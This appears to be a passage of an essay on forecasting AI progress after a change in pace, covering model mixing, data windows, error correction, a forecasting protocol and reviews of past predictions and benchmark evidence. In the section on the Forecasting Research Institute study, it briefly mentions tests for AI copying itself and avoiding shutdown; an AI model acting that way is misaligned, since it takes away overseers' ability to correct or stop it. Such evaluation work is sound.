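Giving the new regime some weight at the start does little harm to a forecaster's score if the regime is wrong, and limits the loss if it is right. A forecaster who starts with 20% on it and updates correctly will have a total logarithmic score at most 1.6 points worse than someone who knew from the beginning that it was right, however many forecasts they make. Starting at 0.1% raises the maximum loss to 6.9 points. Starting at zero removes the limit, since no evidence can raise a weight of zero.

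The same applies after the new regime has started to look right. If ten results in a row favour it by 5 to 1, its odds exceed two million to one, and it would take about 25 disappointing results, each favouring the old regime by 1.8 to 1, to bring them back to even. Because the regime can change again, that is too many. A simple remedy is to keep a probability of at least 5% on each model, so that about five disappointing results bring the odds back to even.

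The weakness of mixing is that both models can be wrong. A forecaster who considers only the old pace and the current one leaves out the possibility that progress will speed up further or become slower than either. Adding a third model helps if it makes definite predictions. Evidence can't raise or lower the weight on a vague "something else", because nobody can say how probable any result is under it.

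### How much old data to keep

Soon after a break, there are few new results on which to build a new model. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, proved that including older data is often better than the standard solution of using only the new results. Older data pull the estimate towards the past, but they also average out noise, and the benefit can outweigh the harm. Keeping more old data is useful when the break was small, when the old results were less noisy than the new ones, and when there are few new ones.

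In an invented example, a forecaster has two results from after the break and wants to estimate the new average. The table shows the expected squared error as a multiple of the variance of a single result.

| Size of the break, in standard deviations | Two new results only | Adding one old result | Adding eight old results |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
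| 1 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 2.66 |

Dropping the eight old results makes the squared error five times as large if nothing has changed (0.50 instead of 0.10), but keeping them after a big break increases it by an even larger factor.

Forecasters rarely know when a break happened or how big it was. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest making several forecasts, each with data going back a different distance, and averaging them. The weights can be equal or can favor the versions that have predicted best lately. Picking the best version may work when the break is large and obvious, but averaging is safer for smaller breaks. They also advise against using very short spans of data, and recommend at least two or three results for every unknown in the model. A straight trend line has two unknowns, its level and its slope, so it needs at least four to six results.

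Two years of annual scores are too few to fit a new trend in AI. Counting every new model's score as a separate result helps, but successive models have much in common, so each score adds less information than an independent result would.

### Correcting by recent errors

Another remedy is to adjust the model's output without changing the model. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, assume that economists always work with flawed models and that the average level of what they forecast sometimes shifts without warning. After such a shift, the model repeatedly misses in the same direction. One simple defence is to add the latest error to the next forecast. If the last forecast was 20 points too low, the forecaster raises the next one by 20.

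Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, explains that such corrections reduce bias but usually make forecasts more variable. The last error was partly luck, and the correction carries that luck into the next forecast. Suppose a model's forecasts are 20 points too low on average and the results also scatter by 10 points. Without a correction, the typical error is √(20² + 10²), or about 22 points. A correction removes the bias but adds the last result's noise to the next one's, so the typical error is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. If the model had no bias, the correction would raise the typical error from 10 points to about 14.

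Correcting by the latest error improves forecasts on average only when the bias is larger than the noise. With the average of the last four errors, the bias only has to be larger than half the noise, but the correction takes four rounds to adjust fully when the bias shifts.

The discount for overoptimism is a correction of this kind, and many of the errors behind it date from the 1960s and concern machines that ran hand-written rules. Correcting for recent errors instead would raise forecasts of benchmark scores. Either correction should use errors made by the same forecasters on the same kind of question. It also matters whether the forecasters have already learned from those errors. Todd reports that his forecasts became more accurate after he fixed his mistakes at the end of 2025, so adding his earlier errors to his later forecasts would probably overcorrect.

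### What Todd got wrong

Todd habitually forecast halfway between the slow trend and the fast one, which is different from mixing two models. If the slow trend leads to a score of 30% and the fast one to 70%, the halfway forecast is 50%, which neither trend predicts. A forecaster with a mixture would expect a score near 30% or near 70%. If errors around each trend are typically 15 points, a score of 68% is about 25 times as likely under the fast trend as under the slow one. A forecaster who had weighted the two equally would then give the fast trend 96%, and should base the next forecast almost entirely on it. Someone who had simply forecast 50% might think only that the result was a bit high. Todd adds that he gave too little weight to further acceleration, which would have been a third model.

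He also misjudged the size of gains on benchmarks. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big as one from 10% to 20%. He had been treating the rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%.

The choice of scale can matter more than the choice of trend. Suppose a score has just gone from 2% to 4% in six months, and the forecaster extends this for two more years:

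- Adding 2 points every six months gives 12%.
- Doubling the score every six months gives 64%.
- Multiplying the odds of a correct answer by the same factor each time gives 42%.

The score cannot keep doubling for long, because one more doubling would take it past 100%. Odds avoid this problem, so they are the better default. They also let forecasters correct for recent errors without exceeding 100%. Forecasters in the 2021 contest expected 13% on MATH, and the result was 50%. Adding that 37-point error to a later forecast of 70% would give an impossible 107%. In odds, the 2021 forecast was too low by a factor of about 6.7, and the same correction turns 70% into 94%.

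Todd also overestimated the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas, which is partly why he gave AI a low chance of solving a famous open problem. His estimate of the gap was a reasonable guess about how one ability carries over to another. A forecaster can make such a guess easier to revise by writing it as a separate step. To use invented figures, a 7% forecast might combine a 35% chance that AI masters the hardest benchmark in time with a 20% chance that it then solves an open problem. Once AI has mastered the benchmark, the forecast should rise to 20%.

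### When two sides try to agree on a test

People could, in principle, settle disagreements about AI by naming events that would change their minds. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about AI to try this, and described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

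The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Half of the six who lowered their estimates cited a development outside the project, the growing attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Lack of effort does not seem to explain the continuing disagreement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

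One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would discover that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A much larger effect would be surprising, because if both sides knew of a question that would probably bring them together, they would already disagree less.

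Starting from a very low probability also limits how much a single event can change someone's estimate. The institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and considers some event 20% likely. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.4%, and if not, it falls to 0.4%. The event would be reasonably strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.5, but the sceptic would still consider the risk low.

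The participants largely agreed that powerful AI would probably come. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Test results in 2030 can do little to settle a disagreement of that kind. A dispute over whether AI has entered a new regime should be easier to settle, because the two sides expect different results within a year or two.

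Tetlock and colleagues propose that opponents design such tests together and state in advance how much each possible result would change their views. If one side gives a result a 10% chance and the other gives it 50%, the likelihood ratio is 5, and neither can dispute it later. Both sides also agree to limit the excuses they will accept, so neither can dismiss an unwelcome result by calling the study flawed.

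They also need to agree on what the test measures. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) gives an example. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with a set that superforecasters made in 2024. In a survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat those forecasts by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did. But many respondents argued that this would mean little. They pointed out that a lot of the questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. They also objected that new systems take the test every two weeks, so one might pass by luck. If each attempt had a 2% chance of a lucky pass, the chance of at least one in 50 attempts would be 64%.

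Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play down the benchmark. But these objections are much more useful in advance than they would be after an AI system had won, because whoever raises them can still ask for a better test, such as one with a fixed number of attempts.

### A written protocol

The following steps fit on a page, and a forecaster should write down the answers before the next results arrive.

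1. **Question.** State the milestone, the deadline and who will decide whether it has happened.
2. **Old model.** Name the reference class and its base rate, and give the probability of the milestone if the old process continues.
3. **New model.** Name the cause that may have changed, and give the probability if the change lasts. Add a faster or slower model if either is plausible.
4. **Weights.** Choose starting weights from how often such changes have happened before. Never let any model fall below 5%.
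5. **Tests.** List the results due in the next year, including some from areas where progress has been slow. Write down how probable each one is under each model, and use odds to extend benchmark scores.
6. **Updates.** After each result, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio. Treat results that share a cause, such as several benchmarks on the same AI model, as less than separate evidence. Take a large step if the numbers call for one.
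7. **Repairs.** Once a year, re-estimate each model from several lengths of past data. Correct it by recent errors only if they are larger than the noise and the model does not already allow for them.
8. **Acting on the new model.** Choose the weight at which plans will change, according to the harm from acting too early or too late. It might be 60%.
9. **Returning to the old base rate.** Choose a lower weight, such as 30%, at which plans will change back. The gap prevents a single result from reversing them. Also name the events that would count most towards a return, such as two years in which training computation grows at less than half its recent rate and new AI models fall short of the trend.
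10. **What to return to.** Go back to the old pace of progress, but start from what AI can do by then. A slowdown would not undo the progress already made, so the old waiting times would still be too long.

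## Where expecting delay still works

The old base rate can still work for some questions about AI after the pace of progress has changed for others. To score well on a benchmark, a model has to solve tasks prepared in advance, often with answers a computer can check. Paid work is messier, and employers want it done correctly nearly every time. Companies then have to adopt the technology and reorganise around it before it can affect the whole economy. Each of these steps can add a delay, and forecasters have made different errors about each.

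| Question | Recent forecasts | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for 2026 | Mostly too slow |
| Reliable work without help | Estimates extended from benchmark trends | Too fast |
| Adoption | Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Slightly too slow |
| Growth and employment | Little effect by 2026 | About right |

On benchmarks, even people who try to correct for past caution still underestimate progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete half of the software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March a new model could already complete half of those that take about 12 hours, and that she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

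### What company leaders promised

Todd found that leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, and only by a little. By his rule, what they expected within six months took six to 18 months, a lateness factor of 1 to 3. The table shows the same comparison for some of their best-known statements.

| Who and when | Statement | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than the smartest human | End of 2025 | Missed |
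| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | End of 2025 | True of programming, but not of most work |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | A month late inside Anthropic, missed elsewhere |
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |

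Amodei's score depends on whose code we count. In October 2025, seven months after his prediction, he said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies that worked with it. Given his six-month limit, that is a lateness factor of about 1.2. For programmers in general, the prediction was plainly false at the deadline.

Altman was right about one occupation, programming. By September 2025 Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year, but agents that order food or book travel struggled to find users. That autumn Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the industry's "year of agents" was really the "decade of agents". According to the newsletter Understanding AI, he thought the need to raise money had pushed AI leaders to make unrealistic promises.

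OpenAI met its research intern target on time, but it also chose what counted as one. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate.

OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Multiplying the wait by 1 to 3 gives a range from March 2028 to early 2033. That upper limit is probably too early, because Todd reviewed only 18 months of progress. Something promised in six months that was going to take three years would still have been unfinished when he scored it, and promises about 2028 are not due yet. Simon's 1960 prediction is still unfulfilled after more than three times the wait he predicted, which a review in 1962 could not have shown.

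### The authors of AI 2027 mark their own work

Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI automates programming, then AI research, and becomes far more capable than any human during 2027. They included many numbers in the scenario, partly so that people could check them.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored those predictions by the pace of progress, where 100% means exactly on schedule. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% on the quantitative measures and judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule. They raised the figure to about 75% in July, after more data came in. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%.

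At 65% of the predicted pace, something the scenario places a year ahead arrives after about 18 months, or 1.5 times the predicted wait. At 75%, it arrives after 16 months, or 1.3 times the wait. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have made the forecasts that AI researchers gave in 2016 less accurate, but it would have improved this group's.

The errors were uneven:

- **Software repair.** The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.
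- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- **Valuation.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. In the scenario, leading companies reached that value in June.
- **Length of coding tasks.** Progress ran at 104% of the pace in the authors' model but only 66% of the pace on the graph they published, which contained an error.

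The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Averaging over categories gives 58 to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the second method worse and used the lower, category-based result as their headline.

In February they estimated that if the slower pace continued, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between mid-2028 and mid-2030, after allowing for slower growth in computation and staff. They no longer expect that delay. Early in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the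 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company will probably have AI in 2027 that it would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers.

That is a large change to base mainly on one estimate with a wide range. If the true figure is 1.3, most of the surprise disappears.

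### Short tasks inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam drew nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares two kinds of evidence about the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. One converts Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores into METR's task lengths, which gave an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September. The other is data on how AI performs in real work inside AI companies. Naam puts the benchmark estimate at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compared estimates for the same models, the gaps shrank to 33-fold and 41-fold. He adds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

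OpenAI's published success rates, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), allow a rough check. They cover tasks that would take a person two to four hours and four to eight hours, treated here as 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The check assumes that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same amount. In October the odds were 0.85 for the shorter tasks and 0.54 for the longer ones, so doubling the length divided the odds by about 1.6. An 80% success rate means odds of 4. Raising the odds from 0.85 to 4 takes about 3.4 halvings, which shortens the task from 2.8 hours to about 16 minutes.

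| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success without help, 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Naam's 12 minutes therefore looks about right, and so does his claim that this length has grown slowly. But the length at 50% success grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is close to the recent pace on METR's benchmark tasks, for which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, give doubling times of four and four and a half months. The agents learned to do many more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. (The 80% figures are the less certain, since they lie well outside the range of the data.)

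OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which jobs they give agents. The figures understate progress if researchers hand over harder jobs as agents improve, and overstate it if they have learned which jobs suit agents. The choice of jobs matters a lot because agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing code to run finished models.

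Counting every human intervention as a failure is the right standard for forecasting when AI will work alone, though it is strict, because a junior employee who asked one question would fail. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks in OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one intervention.

One of the three objections Naam considers is that Epoch AI's index may be a poor basis for the comparison. This objection has some merit, because the 26.7-hour figure was converted, not measured. METR's measured figure in May was 3.1 hours, for an Anthropic model, about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Much of the 133-fold gap comes from extending the trend, though a 15-fold gap is still large.

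Another objection is that some tasks may be impossible. If, for illustration, 15% of real assignments were too badly specified for anyone to complete, an agent that succeeded at 90% of the others would have an overall success rate of 0.85 × 0.9, or about 77%, and would not reach 80% at any task length.

The remaining objection is that Anthropic may simply be far ahead. METR's estimate fits this, but Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from its report. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, is closer to Naam's view. It finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, although AI has automated some parts of it. Estimates from inside a company can also be too high. The August update by Lifland and colleagues cites a survey in which Anthropic staff reported that AI made programmers four times as fast on average,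 whereas a METR study measured a gain of only 4 to 20%. METR thought its figure was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

AI is normally much better at some kinds of work than at others. In a note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) reported that AI could handle tasks of similar length in mathematics and software, but that tasks requiring it to use a computer by sight had to be 40 to 100 times shorter. METR also mostly builds tasks that models might manage within a year or two, which favours the kinds of work where progress is likely.

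Work that depends on judgement has lagged too. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added more open-ended tasks. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the results useful. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports that recent models were "borderline above the bar" on this task, when a year earlier they had been "clearly below" it. Expecting delay is still accurate for this kind of work, but it may not be for long.

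### Why adoption takes time

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that adoption will be slow. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the spread of those products through society. A new model can appear in months, but organisations change their habits, rules and staff much more slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its abilities improve quickly.

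Electric motors are the standard precedent for slow adoption, and Understanding AI retells the economist Paul David's 1990 account of them. Manufacturers could buy motors in the 1880s, but factories did not use them widely until the 1920s. A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one central shaft. Putting a small motor at each workstation saved energy and let owners arrange the floor as they liked, but only after they had rebuilt the factory. Learning how to do that took years of trial and error. Computers followed a similar course. Intel sold its first general-purpose chips in the early 1970s, but American productivity did not surge until 1997.

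AI companies face smaller versions of the same problem. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report of a study in which programming agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review it all. Writing code faster only lengthens the queue for review. The newsletter Gradient Updates points out that most emails take less than an hour to write, well within the task lengths that AI manages on benchmarks, yet billions of people still write their own.

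Sceptics have also overstated this case. A 2025 MIT study found that 95% of companies' trials of custom-built AI tools failed, but many sceptics cite that figure as if it covered all AI trials. Trials of general-purpose models such as ChatGPT led to successful use 40% of the time, a respectable rate for a technology companies had only just started to try.

Forecasts of AI adoption for the end of 2025 were slightly too low, but the promise that agents would join the workforce that year was too optimistic. Both errors were possible because people were doing 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help by the end of the year, which is fast adoption for a new tool but leaves about 94% of tasks done without it.

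### Growth and employment

Forecasts that AI would have little early effect on GDP and employment have held up best. Even Todd, who expected AI's abilities to improve quickly, wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while.

Building data centres adds to a country's GDP, but GDP leaves out imports, so money spent on foreign chips and equipment adds little. The larger predictions are about the effect of using AI, which should show up as higher productivity.

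Karpathy goes further and expects never to see AI in the growth figures. He argues that computers and mobile phones spread so gradually that their effects merged into the existing trend, and that AI will do the same. His base rate comes from two or three technologies, all of which needed people to operate them, so it would be a poor guide to an AI that could take over whole jobs.

A few years of correct forecasts can't settle that question. Someone who predicted every year from 1885 that electric motors would not transform factories that year would have been right for about 35 years and then wrong when it mattered most. The forecast of no effect is trustworthy for next year, but less so for each year after that.

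### Freelance work

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. They gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. At the time, this was a strong argument that benchmark scores do not carry over to paid work.

But the 2.5% score from October 2025 describes older models and is a poor guide to what agents can do a year later. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks.

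The index is closer to real work than most benchmarks are, but each project comes with a finished brief, and no client changes the request halfway through. Even if an agent succeeded at half of the projects, someone would have to check every result, and a client who needs an expert to do that may save little. At a 95% success rate, the client could check only a sample, so the economic effect could arrive quite suddenly after years of rising scores and little other change.

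### Discarding every discount

A forecaster who has underestimated AI progress on benchmarks several times would be wrong to conclude that delay should no longer be expected on any question. Like the sceptic, that forecaster would be applying a lesson from one question to all the others.

In an invented example, a technology needs ten years to become capable enough, two more to become reliable, four for companies to adopt it and four to affect productivity, or 20 years in total. If research becomes five times faster, the first stage shrinks to two years and the total falls to 12. A forecaster who still predicts 20 years is off by eight years, and so is one who divides the whole wait by five and predicts four.

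Even forecasts of capability can overshoot when progress does speed up. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) describes reasonably compelling arguments for expecting very fast progress that year. Based on these arguments, AI might by August complete half of the software tasks that take a person eight hours. Progress did speed up, but not by that much. The length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. The people who expected a larger jump were right that the growth of reinforcement learning would speed up progress, but they overestimated its effect.

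The later steps can change as well. If AI learns to review code reliably, the queue for human reviewers will shrink, and so will the delay it causes. AI companies may also avoid slow adoption when they use AI to improve AI, because they don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to buy it. The AI 2027 group's predictions depend on this. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore poor evidence against a rapid acceleration of AI research, which depends on how well agents work inside a few companies. On that question, METR's estimate for Anthropic conflicts with Google's finding, and OpenAI's figures show fast gains on long tasks but poor reliability.

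A forecaster should keep a separate discount for each step and drop it when the discounted forecasts for that step start to fail. For adoption, one test is Todd's prediction that people will do 12% of work tasks with AI's help by 2027. If he is right, the share will have doubled in two years at most, and the 40-year wait for electric motors will no longer be enough reason to expect a similar wait for AI.
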